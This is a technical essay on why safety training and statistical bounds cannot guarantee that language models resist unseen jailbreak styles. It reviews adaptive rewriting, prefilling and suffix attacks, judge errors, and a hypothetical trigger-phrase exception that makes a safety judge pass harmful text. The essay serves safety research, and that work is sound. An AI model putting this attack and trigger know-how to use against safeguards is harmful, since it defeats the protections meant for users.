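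The final stage of Hu and colleagues' method scores the reasoning and the answer separately and concentrates training on whichever is more at fault. Average failure rates on SorryBench then fell to between 0.6% and 3.4%. However, this stage took its prompts from the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, which may overlap with SorryBench's styles. Ordinary DPO avoids this problem because its preference data came from BeaverTails. It reached average failure rates of about 1% on the two newer Llama models, so low rates on altered requests are possible without jailbreak prompts in the fine-tuning data.

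Kumar and colleagues measured novelty directly by training a simple classifier to tell their training prompts from the test prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored between 0.96 and 1.00 for the three test datasets and 0.50 for two halves of the training data. These scores show that the datasets differ, but a classifier can separate them by features that have no bearing on safety, such as length or the habit of phrasing requests as commands. The scores are therefore little evidence of how hard the shift is for the model.

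The starting model is another possible source of leakage. Cao and colleagues began with models that Meta and Alibaba had already tuned, perhaps on similar attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried to avoid this by starting from models whose refusals had been removed, which gave harmful answers to 73% to 94% of the test requests. But removing a model's refusals may not remove what it learned about harmful requests, so the new training may partly have restored old behaviour. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by starting from pretrained models.

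### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

The most informative comparison by Cao and colleagues uses the same attack in two ways. They tested their Llama model on requests that an attacking model had rewritten to defeat GPT-4o-mini, leaving the requests unchanged, and it failed on 10.2%. When the attacking model instead rewrote requests in response to the Llama model's own answers, the Llama model failed on 30.4%. The HarmBench classifier gave lower rates, 3.8% and 9.9%, with a similar ratio.

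This kind of rewriting was in the training data, but it was still the most successful attack on the model in the main tests. The three attack methods absent from training succeeded 0.6% to 15.0% of the time. An attacker's ability to respond to the model can therefore matter more than whether the attack style is new.

Further training can reduce this weakness. When Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward safe summaries and answers, the failure rate under adaptive rewriting fell to 3.2%, and tree search succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Llama Guard supplied both the reward and these scores, so the model might have learned to score well on Llama Guard specifically. Under the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in training, the average failure rate across all the main tests was 0.4%.

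In Kumar and colleagues' tests on Qwen3, Staged-Competence worked better against fixed attacks than adaptive ones. It reduced the average success rate of the two fixed attacks, prefilling and suffixes, from 46% to 18%. Their reported averages imply that the rate for three attacks that adapt to the model fell only from 49% to 40%. On Yi, the rate for the adaptive attacks fell much further, from 34% to 9%. The adaptive tests used only 40 harmful behaviours each, and the attackers had small budgets. Kumar and colleagues ran one of the adaptive attacks without restarts and describe its success rates as a lower bound on what a longer search would achieve.

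### Errors by the judges

Only automated judges checked most of these answers, and judges can disagree widely about the same answers. When Cao and colleagues tested a competing safety method, STAIR-DPO, against adaptive rewriting on Llama 3.1, its failure rate was 57.8% according to Llama Guard and 12.1% according to the HarmBench classifier. Failure rates from studies with different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

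Some of the judge's errors are false alarms. Cao and colleagues show a case in which their model refused to help plan a killing, saying that the request violated its policy, and the judge still marked the reply unsafe. They consider such cases extremely rare, but when the true failure rate is below 1%, even a few false alarms can account for much of the measured rate.

Missed harm can be a larger problem. Kumar and colleagues drew 100 answers that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, had called safe and 100 that it had called unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's labels or which model had written each answer. They agreed with the judge on 93%, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge had called a harmful answer safe.

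Kumar and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are slight underestimates, but the correction could be substantial because the judge labels most of a well-tuned model's answers safe. If 13% of those answers were harmful, the 9.9% failure rate for Staged-Competence would rise to about 21%. That estimate is probably too high, since the sample included untuned models, whose answers are more likely to be harmful even when labelled safe. If 5% were harmful, the corrected rate would still be about 14%.

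The same judge also selected the training data, keeping only pairs in which it labelled the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. If it fails to detect some kind of harm, the preferred answers may contain that harm, and the test scores would not show it.

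## Bounds that add a term for the size of the shift

The experiments on unseen jailbreak styles set no limit on the failure rate for the next one. Domain-adaptation theory looks for such a limit by measuring how far the deployment distribution D′ is from the training distribution D. Its bounds take one of two general forms:

R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + shift, or R_D′(h) ≤ shift × R_D(h).

A held-out test or a complexity bound supplies the limit on R_D(h). The hard part is getting a number for the shift.

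### Total variation and density ratios

Let F be the set of prompts on which the model fails. The risk over D is the probability that D gives to F, and the risk over D′ is the probability that D′ gives to F. The total-variation distance TV(D, D′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of prompts. F is such a set, so

R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + TV(D, D′).

This holds for every model, as long as the right response to a prompt is the same in deployment as in training.

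For the multiplied form, let w(x) = D′(x)/D(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times likelier a prompt is in deployment than in training. Reweighting the average over D gives

R_D′(h) = E_D[w(x) · ℓ(h, x)] ≤ w_max · R_D(h),

where w_max is the largest ratio. The reweighting works only if D gives positive probability to every prompt that D′ can produce, because otherwise it divides by zero.

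If a few prompts have extreme ratios, the developer can use the average squared ratio instead of the maximum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for a loss of 0 or 1,

R_D′(h) ≤ √(E_D[w²] · R_D(h)).

E_D[w²] equals 1 + χ²(D′‖D), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The table shows all three bounds for a model with a risk of 0.1% over D. In each row, one style's share of the prompts changes, while the mix of prompts within that style and the relative proportions of the other styles stay the same.

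| Style's share in training → deployment | Total variation | Largest ratio | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 60% | 55.1% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.01% → 100% | 100.1% | 1,000% | 316% |
| 0% → 100% | 100.1% | no finite bound | no finite bound |

The ratio bound is useful when a common style becomes more common. As in the 20-style example, an overall risk of 0.1% allows a failure rate of at most 2% on a style that makes up 5% of D. If that style's share rises to 60%, its failures add at most 60% of 2%, or 1.2%, to the overall risk.

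For the rare style, the ratio is 1/0.0001 = 10,000, so the limit on the failure rate is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which is vacuous because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. Failing on every prompt in that style would add only 0.0001 to the model's risk over D, a tenth of the 0.001 allowed, so no bound that uses only the overall risk and the style's share could rule out such a failure.

A lower training risk would help, but showing that the risk is low enough takes far more prompts than testing the rare style directly. To limit the failure rate on the rare style to 1%, the developer needs a training risk of at most one in a million, which takes about 3 million prompts without a failure to establish. About 300 of those prompts would be in the rare style. Testing 300 prompts from that style directly, also without a failure, gives the same 1% limit.

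The developer may not even know the ratio. A sample of 3,000 prompts from D has a 74% chance of containing none in the rare style. Such a sample is compatible with a ratio of 10,000, 100,000 or no finite ratio at all.

### A distance that depends on the models

Total variation considers every possible set of prompts, including sets that no judge would ever get wrong together. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a distance that considers only the sets on which two models from a chosen class H disagree. For classifiers with two labels, such as safety judges, their bound is

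R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + ½ · d_HΔH(D, D′) + λ.

To find d_HΔH, take two models from H, compare how often they disagree on prompts from D and on prompts from D′, choose the pair for which the difference is largest, and double it. The last term is the joint error,

λ = min over h in H of [R_D(h) + R_D′(h)],

which is the lowest total error that any single model in the class achieves on the two distributions.

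To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves the minimum. If h errs on a deployment prompt, then either h* errs on it too or the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate on D′ is at most their disagreement rate on D plus half the divergence. On D, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their disagreement rate there is at most R_D(h) + R_D(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

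Estimating the divergence requires prompts from both distributions but no labels. If the class H is large, the divergence is likely to be close to its maximum. Suppose H contains one judge that labels every prompt safe and another that labels a prompt unsafe exactly when it comes from D′. They agree on every prompt from D and disagree on every prompt from D′, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish their training prompts from their test prompts, and it separated them almost perfectly. A judge with billions of weights could presumably do the same.

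A smaller class would have a smaller divergence, but the joint error λ could then be large. If no judge in H can decode an encoded request, for example, none does well on both plain and encoded prompts. Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD* that calculating λ requires deployment labels, so a developer without them has to assume that λ is small. For a capable class this may well be true, since some setting of the weights probably labels both kinds of prompt correctly. But training on D may not find that setting, and the divergence term has to account for that possibility.

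Other versions separate changes in the prompts from changes in the right labels. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives one that adds the total variation to the average difference between the training and deployment labelling rules. Both terms double if the comparison is with the best model for deployment instead of the best model for training. A related bound by Han Zhao and co-authors (2019) averages the label difference over D or over D′, whichever average is smaller. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) shows that this average is ill-defined when the supports differ, because training data do not determine a label for prompts that D never produces.

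A written safety policy partly avoids that problem because it can define which answers are harmful in any style. If the policy stays the same, the label difference is zero. The remaining term is the distance between the prompts, which is at its maximum for a style that never occurs in training.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for a shifted distribution

Pascal Germain and co-authors combined these ideas with PAC-Bayes in 2013. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, restate the result. It begins with two models drawn independently from the posterior Q, such as two noisy copies of a safety judge. With only two labels, exactly one copy is wrong whenever they disagree. The average risk is therefore

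R_D(Q) = ½ · d_D(Q) + e_D(Q),

where d_D(Q) is the probability that the copies disagree on a prompt from D, and e_D(Q) is the probability that both are wrong. The same identity holds for D′, and subtracting one from the other gives

R_D′(Q) ≤ R_D(Q) + ½ · |d_D′(Q) − d_D(Q)| + |e_D′(Q) − e_D(Q)|.

The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds R_D(Q) by the empirical risk and the KL term.

The disagreement term is much easier to work with than d_HΔH because it is an average over copies of one judge, whereas d_HΔH requires a search over a whole class for the worst pair. A developer can measure the disagreement term on unlabelled prompts. If the copies disagree on 4% of training prompts and 30% of deployment prompts, the term adds 13 percentage points to the bound.

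The change in joint error can't be estimated without deployment labels, and for jailbreaks it may be the larger term. Suppose every noisy copy accepts every harmful prompt in a 21st style. The copies never disagree on that style, so the disagreement term stays near zero while the joint error rises to 100%. Huang and colleagues say the joint-error term captures a mismatch in how the two domains assign labels. In this example the labelling rule is the same in both domains, and the term is large only because the copies all make the same mistake.

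Germain and co-authors later published a version with a density ratio, which in its simplest case is

R_D′(Q) ≤ ½ · d_D′(Q) + w_max · e_D(Q) + η.

Here w_max is the largest ratio within the support of D, and η is at most the share of deployment outside that support. The general version replaces w_max with an average of some power of the ratio. This bound has an advantage over the plain ratio bound because the ratio multiplies only the errors that both copies make. The developer can measure the disagreement on unlabelled deployment prompts and the joint error on labelled training prompts, but still needs to know w_max and η. With a ratio of 10,000, even a joint error of 0.05% gives a limit of 5. If all deployment prompts are in a new style, η can be 1.

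Huang and colleagues also extend the difference version to data in which each observation depends on earlier ones. This is relevant to attack logs, since attackers learn from a model's previous answers. Their proof replaces the assumption of independent sampling with a limit on how much the loss varies given earlier observations. This changes the complexity term but leaves both shift terms unchanged. The joint error is still unknown. When they use the bound to update forecasting models, they replace the disagreement with a similar quantity that suits numerical predictions.

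### The coverage coefficient in preference training

Preference training adds another distribution shift, because the model is trained on its own answers, which change during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the chat model to write answers that score highly. The reward model learned from answers by earlier models, so it may be less accurate on the chat model's new answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the effect of this mismatch.

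The chat model π_θ is trained to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where r is a reward between 0 and 1 for answer y to prompt x. The second part penalises the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref. Because its logarithm can be extreme for rare answers, developers often clip it to lie between −τ and τ. Tang and colleagues compare the score that the developer computes, using the learned reward and the clipped penalty, with the score under the true reward and the exact penalty. They split the difference into three parts.

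**Sampling error** comes from using n prompts and K answers to each. For a fixed model it is at most

(1 + 2βτ) · [√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nK)].

With 10,000 prompts, four answers to each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.044.

The **KL-clipping error** is β times the average amount that clipping removes, and more data would not reduce it. With β = 0.05, if 2% of answers exceed the threshold by an average of 5, the error is 0.005.

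**Reward-shift error** is at most C(θ) · √L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution and

C(θ) = √(1 + χ²(D_θ‖D_train))

is the coverage coefficient. D_train is the distribution of prompts and answers behind the reward model, and D_θ is the distribution that the tuned chat model produces in deployment. The derivation is the Cauchy–Schwarz step from the chi-squared bound, with the reward model's error in place of the failure indicator. A reward model with a typical error of 0.1 contributes at least 0.1 even if nothing has shifted, which is already more than twice the sampling error.

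Tang and colleagues show that C(θ) is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor is the square root of the average squared density ratio between deployment prompts and the prompts in the preference data. The policy factor is the same quantity for answers, calculated at the prompt where it is largest.

Either factor can make the bound vacuous. If each of the 200 tokens in an answer independently multiplies the average squared ratio by 1.02, the product is about 52. The policy factor is then at least 7.2, and the bound allows a reward-shift error of up to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the rare jailbreak style, the prompt factor is √10,000 = 100, so the bound allows a reward-shift error of up to 10 even if the answers to each prompt have not shifted.

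The theorem also requires that deployment puts no weight outside the support of D_train. Answers usually meet this condition because a language model gives every token some probability unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones. Prompts may not meet it, and if nobody collected preferences on a new style of prompt, C(θ) is infinite when that style appears.

In Tang and colleagues' PAC-Bayes version, the KL divergence between posterior and prior appears only in the sampling error. A shorter adaptor file or a flatter minimum can reduce that error, but neither makes the reward model more accurate on unfamiliar answers. Tang and colleagues note that L usually can't be observed directly, because people's choices show which answer they prefer, not the true reward of either. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what data to collect than for certifying a model. They suggest collecting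 preferences on prompts and answers closer to those the tuned model will produce, which lowers C(θ).

### Distances that stay finite without overlap

A density ratio compares how often the same prompt appears in each distribution. The Wasserstein distance compares different prompts, so it stays finite even if the supports have nothing in common. Pair each training prompt with a deployment prompt so that the pairs together reproduce both distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁(D, D′) is the smallest average distance within pairs that any such pairing achieves. If moving a prompt by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then

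R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + L · W₁(D, D′).

L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Suppose every deployment prompt is in a 21st style, at a distance of 0.5 from the training prompts, and the training risk is 0.1%. With L = 0.1, the bound is 5.1%, even though no training prompt is in the new style. With L = 2, the bound is 100.1%.

The bound's usefulness therefore depends on L and on how the distance between two texts is defined. One option is to count the tokens that must change to turn one text into the other. Changing one word can turn a request the judge handles correctly into one it gets wrong, so L may be 1, the highest possible value for a loss of 0 or 1. Any prompt that has to change moves by at least one token, so W₁ is at least as large as the total variation. When L is 1, the bound is therefore no better than the total-variation bound.

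Measuring distance by meaning puts a disguised request close to the plain one, since both ask for the same thing, but it makes L very large. If the model refuses the plain request and complies with the disguised one, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 over almost no distance, so a jailbreak is evidence that the model's behaviour does not vary smoothly with meaning.

A third option is distance between the model's internal representations. Chen and Xia (2026) use this for image classifiers in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, because the Lipschitz constants of whole networks such as transformers are hard to analyse. They take the representation as the input and treat only the final linear layer as the model, which makes its Lipschitz constant L easy to calculate. The distance to a new style of prompt then depends on the earlier layers, so nobody knows that distance before seeing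 some prompts in that style.

Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, instead analyse the whole transformer, using a stronger kind of smoothness. A function belongs to the Gevrey class of order s if, on any bounded region, its k-th derivatives are at most c · Rᵏ · (k!)ˢ in size, for some constants c and R. If F is the model, G the correct function and d the Wasserstein-1 distance between training and test inputs, their bound is

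E_D′[‖F(x) − G(x)‖²] ≤ 6A² · exp(−C · d^(−1/(s+1)) · ln(1/d)) + 3ε + 3L²d².

Here ε is the error on the training distribution, L is the Lipschitz constant of G, and A and C are other constants. The first term is tiny when d is very small, reaches 6A² at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, and is higher for larger d.

Wang and colleagues tested small GPT-2 models on numerical tasks. In one, the model had to average four numbers and square the result. The training numbers had fractional parts below 0.5, and the test numbers had fractional parts of 0.5 or more. Errors grew as the test numbers moved further away, as the theory predicts. However, the calculated upper limits on d for this task range from 2 to 22, and at those values the formula guarantees very little. Wang and colleagues also chose the constants in their theoretical curves to show the shape of the bound, so the match with the measured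 errors is not evidence of the bound's size.

The smoothness argument also has a gap. Wang and colleagues include ReLU in their list of transformer components, but this activation function has no derivative at zero and therefore belongs to no Gevrey class. The argument can work for networks with smooth activations, but real chat models also read discrete tokens and sample their answers, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge their analysis omits. They exclude adversarial shifts and call their bounds "qualitative guides rather than predictive tools".

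### What developers can estimate, and from which data

Recent work has tried to make every term in a shift bound measurable. In their 2026 paper, Chen and Xia avoid the ill-defined label term by comparing labels across nearby pairs of inputs. Their bound is

R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + L_h · L′ · S_input + L″ · S_label.

S_input is a version of the Wasserstein distance with a small extra term that makes the best pairing unique. S_label is the average difference between the labels within each pair. L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the model, and L′ and L″ measure how fast the loss changes with the prediction and the label, respectively. S_label can be positive even when the safety policy is unchanged, because the pairing may match a harmful prompt with a harmless one nearby.

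In high dimensions, the distance between the two samples is far too large an estimate of S_input. The estimate's bias shrinks like N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d now stands for the number of dimensions, so halving the bias in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many examples. Chen and Xia therefore split each sample in half, measure the distance between the halves, and use it to correct the estimate.

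A small network was trained on 60 families of enzymes, and a bound was estimated for each of 120 other families. The bounds were mostly just above the measured errors, and changes in the labels explained most of the difficulty. On PACS, a set of images in four styles such as photographs and sketches, the bound was looser but followed the same trend as the error.

This method needs labelled examples from deployment as well as training. A developer who has those can run a held-out test on the deployment examples. The shift estimates can still help explain why a model fails, but they don't replace the test. Their accuracy guarantee also holds only above a sample size that the theorem does not specify, so a developer cannot tell whether it covers a particular estimate.

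Mishra and Liu need only labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. They build on a 2023 method by Rosenfeld and Garg, which trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on deployment inputs. If Δ is the critic's disagreement rate in deployment minus its rate in training, the bound is

R_D′(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Δ + √((n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm)) + λ,

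with n training inputs and m deployment inputs. At 10,000 of each and δ = 0.05, the square root adds only 2.7 percentage points. Mishra and Liu improve the method by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing on inputs that could have come from either distribution. This gave tighter bounds on several real datasets, and the bounds remained reliable.

The method assumes that the same labelling rule applies in both domains, which sets λ to zero and is reasonable under a fixed safety policy. It also assumes that the critic's Δ is at least as large as the Δ that the true labels would give. Mishra and Liu justify this second assumption by noting that, in practice, nobody chooses the true labels to make the classifier look bad. In a jailbreak the labels are fixed, but the attacker chooses prompts because the model gets them wrong, which has the same effect as choosing the labels that way.

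A more flexible critic makes the second assumption safer but the bound weaker. If the critic can distinguish the 21st style from the training prompts, it can agree with the judge on every training prompt and disagree on every prompt in the new style, which makes Δ equal to 1 and the bound vacuous. A critic too simple to do this gives a lower number, which is valid only if the judge's real errors on the new style are no worse than those the critic could reproduce. Either way, the developer needs a sample of prompts in the new style, so they cannot compute the bound before the attack appears.

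## Why no bound covers every new jailbreak style

The bounds with a shift term need either a sample of the new prompts or an assumption about them to give a useful number. A better proof would not remove this requirement, because data from the training distribution D are compatible with any behaviour on prompts outside D's support.

### Judges that differ only outside the data

Let h₁ and h₂ be two safety judges that agree on the support of D, like the two models that differed only on the 21st style. On a new style outside the support, h₁ is always right and h₂ is always wrong.

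Suppose a procedure takes a labelled sample and a judge's answers on it, and returns an upper limit on the judge's failure rate in the new style. The limit must hold with probability at least 95% for every judge. For h₂ the only correct limit is 100%, so the procedure must return 100% on at least 95% of samples. It receives the same input for h₁, so it must return 100% just as often. Any such procedure therefore either misses the 95% requirement for some judges or almost always returns an uninformative limit of 100%.

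In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) make the same observation about programs that learn to copy an expert's actions. If the training and deployment situations don't overlap, even infinite training data cannot determine what the expert would do in deployment. They avoid this problem by letting the program stop.

A developer has the judge itself as well as its answers, and a compression bound uses the length of the judge's file. But the length helps very little. Suppose an 80-bit judge makes no errors on 300,567 examples, the size of BeaverTails, and its decoder can also read an exception at the end of the file. The exception consists of a trigger phrase that never occurs in D and an instruction to label any text containing the phrase as safe. A hundred bits are enough for both, with twelve characters at eight bits each for the phrase and four bits for the instruction.

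With the length code included, the 80-bit file takes 91 bits and the 180-bit file takes 194. The formula for Lamb and colleagues' certificates then gives these limits at 95% confidence:

| Judge | Certified risk over D | Failure rate on harmful texts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 0.024% | 0% |
| 80 bits plus a 100-bit exception | 0.048% | 100% |

Both certificates can be true because the exception adds nothing to the risk over D. The longer judge fails every time the exception applies, yet its bound is only 0.024 percentage points higher. With a thousand times as many examples and still no errors, the certificates would fall to about 0.000025% and 0.000049%, but the longer judge would still accept every harmful text with the trigger.

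Lamb and colleagues' decoder cannot read such exceptions, since the bits in its files only set how far each layer moves. But a judge can fail on a style even if its file contains no such exception. The 80-bit judge could also be the one that misses the 21st jailbreak style, and the extra 100 bits could be a patch that catches it. A developer who chose the judge with the better certificate would then pick the one that misses the style.

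### What unlabelled prompts cannot settle

When a new jailbreak style appears, a developer can collect unlabelled prompts in that style. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study how much such unlabelled data helps. In their setting, an algorithm receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled ones from the deployment distribution D′, and must produce a classifier with low error on D′. They consider three assumptions used in the shift bounds: an unchanged labelling rule (covariate shift), a small divergence d_HΔH, and a small joint error λ for the class H of classifiers.

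A small divergence and a small joint error are together enough for generalisation, even for an algorithm that only minimises its training error. The theorems show that neither condition is enough alone, even under covariate shift.

One theorem drops the assumption that the divergence between D and D′ is small. It shows that for every ε > 0 there are distributions D and D′ on which any algorithm can fail, however large its two samples. For each algorithm, some labelling rule satisfies covariate shift and keeps λ at or below ε, but the algorithm still has an error of at least 50% on D′ with probability at least 50%. The theorem requires the class H to contain a few classifiers with nested positive regions, which is true of simple cut-offs and linear classifiers.

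A small example illustrates the proof. Suppose each prompt is a number between 0 and 1, and a judge is a cut-off that labels every prompt below it harmful. In training, all prompts are harmful except those between 0.97 and 0.99. The deployment prompts all lie above 0.99, in the gaps between the training prompts there, so no prompt occurs in both distributions. The deployment prompts could therefore be all harmful or all safe without contradicting any training label. If they are harmful, a cut-off of 1 labels them all correctly and makes 2% errors in training. If they are safe, a cut-off of 0.97 does so with 1% errors in training. The joint error is small in both cases, but the algorithm receives the same data and so cannot distinguish them. Whatever judge it produces, the deployment error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them the judge is wrong at least half the time.

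A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new prompts. The table shows the error rates on D′ in this example when data is plentiful.

| Method | Deployment prompts harmful | Deployment prompts safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (cut-off 0.97) | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighting towards the new prompts (cut-off 1) | 0% | 100% |

The other theorem drops the assumption that the joint error is small. For example, the training prompts could be spread evenly along the whole line and all labelled safe, with the deployment prompts in the gaps between them. Cut-offs can hardly separate the two distributions, so the divergence is tiny, but the deployment prompts may still all be harmful. This result holds whenever the VC dimension of H is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

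A large safety judge probably has a small λ and a large divergence, so it is closer to the first situation, while a judge too small to decode encoded requests is closer to the second.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every labelling rule, but an algorithm may still do well on most real tasks. A written safety policy also provides information that the algorithm in the theorems lacks, because a person can read a disguised request and recognise it as harmful. But to use that information, someone has to label prompts in the new style, and those labels can soon make the old data unnecessary. *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, published in 2020, reports a rule of thumb for when this happens. Let A be the sum of half the divergence, λ and a term for sampling error. Once the developer has about VC(H)/A² labelled deployment examples, adding the old training data does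 more harm than good. For a VC dimension of 100 and A = 0.5, that is about 400 examples.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove a limit that applies even when the supports overlap. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. The labelling rule is the same in both distributions, and every deployment prompt is at least half as likely in training as in deployment. The developer also knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for deployment. Even so, for some such class, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ unless the two samples together contain at least

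√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is less than ½. For prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, |X| is 10¹⁰⁰. With ε = δ = 0.05, the requirement is about 9 × 10⁴⁹ examples. Ben-David and Urner add that most of them can be unlabelled, which is little comfort at this size.

This is consistent with the density-ratio bound, under which a ratio of at most 2 can at most double the risk, because the theorem applies even if the developer cannot reach a low risk in training. Up to half of the training prompts may never occur in deployment, and the known class may fit those prompts badly. A developer who has certified a low training risk can use the ratio bound, but not for a new style outside the support of D.

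### A lower bound on jailbreaking

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) try to prove the stronger claim that jailbreaks of chat models remain possible after safety training. They split each prompt into a concept, such as instructions for making a bomb, and a query, the wording around it. An attacker can change only the query, which is close to what a new jailbreak style does.

Their first result is a PAC-Bayes bound for pretraining. The loss is the total-variation distance between the model's distribution of answers and the true one. If a share α of the pretraining prompts concern harmful concepts, the average loss on those prompts is at most

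(1/α) · [R̂_S + √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n))].

So a model that fits its pretraining data well, including the harmful part, will reproduce harmful answers. Su and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous because they estimate the KL term as roughly the number of weights and n as more than 10¹⁰. For a billion weights and n = 10¹⁰, the square root is 0.22, but it must then be divided by α. The only figure they give for α is 0.2%, from Meta's report on Llama 2. Dividing by that gives 112, although the loss cannot exceed 1. They consider 0.2% far too low, but α would have to be above 22% for the bound to limit the loss on harmful prompts.

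The KL estimate is also flawed because it sets the prior's spread for each weight in proportion to that weight's size after training, while a PAC-Bayes prior must be fixed before the sample is seen. However, the conclusion hardly depends on the theorem, since the untuned models in Hu and colleagues' tests answered most plain harmful requests.

The jailbreaking result describes a model's behaviour on a harmful concept by a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The model is safe on a prompt if the harmful answers together have a probability below some threshold. Alignment, in this framework, means concentrating the probability on safe answers, including refusals. The attacker can move the list by up to a distance ε by changing the query. A model resists only if its list is in a safe core, more than ε away from every harmful list. The lower bound then has the form

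P(jailbreak) ≥ 1 − γ · V.

V is the fraction of the volume of all possible lists that lies in the safe core. γ is the highest density of the aligned models' lists in the core, relative to a uniform distribution over all lists. The probability is over a random draw of the aligned model, so it isn't the share of prompts that succeed against one deployed model.

V is tiny when there are many possible answers. For example, if half of 1,000 answers were harmful and the lists were spread evenly, the harmful answers' total probability would average 50%, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. A list with a harmful total below 10% would be at least 25 standard deviations below that average.

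But no trained model has an even spread. A model that nearly always refuses puts most of its probability on a few answers, so γ can be very large. Suppose V is 0.1% and safety training puts 99% of the models in the core. Then γ is at least 990, and the lower bound on jailbreaking is at most 1%. The theorem makes jailbreaks likely only if safety training has failed to concentrate the models in the core, and developers want to know whether it has failed. The "impossible" in the title therefore depends on an assumption about how well safety training works.

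Yotam Wolf and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with a different argument. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, and argue that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a nonzero probability under the model. Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of this argument. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is e (about 2.7) times likelier under the bad component than under the good one. After 19 sentences, the odds are more than 100 to 1 in favour of the bad component. If its initial weight were a million times smaller, the prompt would need only 14 more sentences to pass 100 to 1.

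Their result is about the existence of a jailbreak prompt, while Su and colleagues bound the chance that an attacker with limited reach succeeds. A developer can't use either result to predict how often prompts in a particular new style will work.

### Whether the assumptions fit current models

Su and colleagues assume that a model can still produce harmful answers after safety training and that its possible outputs include few irrelevant answers. It is hard to satisfy both assumptions exactly. A model that samples from its full distribution gives some probability to every text, including irrelevant answers. Cutting off unlikely tokens removes the irrelevant answers, but in a well-trained model it may also remove the harmful ones.

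A weaker version of the assumption, that the model can still produce harmful answers, is plausible. Su and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got harmful answers to plain requests just by changing the decoding settings. Springer and colleagues' finding that a hundred maths problems can undo much of a model's safety training also suggests that this ability remains in the weights.

How far an attacker can shift a model's answers is harder to judge. The theorem applies only if rewording a prompt can move the answer probabilities by up to ε in the direction the attacker wants, and nobody has measured ε for a deployed model. An encoded request may move a weak model towards nonsense instead of a harmful answer. How much probability a model puts on safe answers also varies with training. Su and colleagues propose a change to RLHF that makes safe responses more likely, and report that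 it beat ordinary RLHF on AdvBench and HarmBench without reducing general performance.

Wolf and co-authors' mixture argument has a similar weakness, since it holds only if each further sentence counts as evidence for the bad component. A safety-tuned model may instead treat a long, suspicious prompt as a reason to refuse, and then the odds of the bad component stop growing. Both arguments also concern a chat model on its own. If a separate judge checks the answer before the user sees it, the attacker has to produce an answer that is harmful and gets past the judge.

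These results give good reason to expect that some jailbreaks survive safety training, but they don't prove it for any particular system. The indistinguishability argument shows only that data from the first 20 styles cannot rule out the 21st succeeding, but this weaker conclusion is much harder to avoid.

### The reply from simplicity

The best reply is that real training does not choose at random among the models that fit the data. Training seems more likely to produce simple functions, and a general rule of refusal may be simpler than a list of styles. Suppose a list of 20 styles takes 2,000 bits to describe, at 100 bits per style, while the rule "refuse requests for serious harm, however worded" takes only 500 because the pretrained model already represents harm. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, the general rule is 2¹⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as the list.

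A method that looked for the shortest file would also leave out the hidden 100-bit exception, because nothing in the training data requires it. If training works roughly like this, safety should carry over to styles nobody trained on, and it partly did in the experiments on unseen styles.

The weak point is the comparison with a list. A pretrained model complies by default, so it needs no listed exception to fail on a new style. The developer has to add refusal, and the shortest rule that fits the data may be narrow, such as refusing requests worded like the training examples. If that rule takes 300 bits, it is shorter than the general rule, which takes 500. Both rules fit the same sample, so we can't tell from the sample which one the model has learned.

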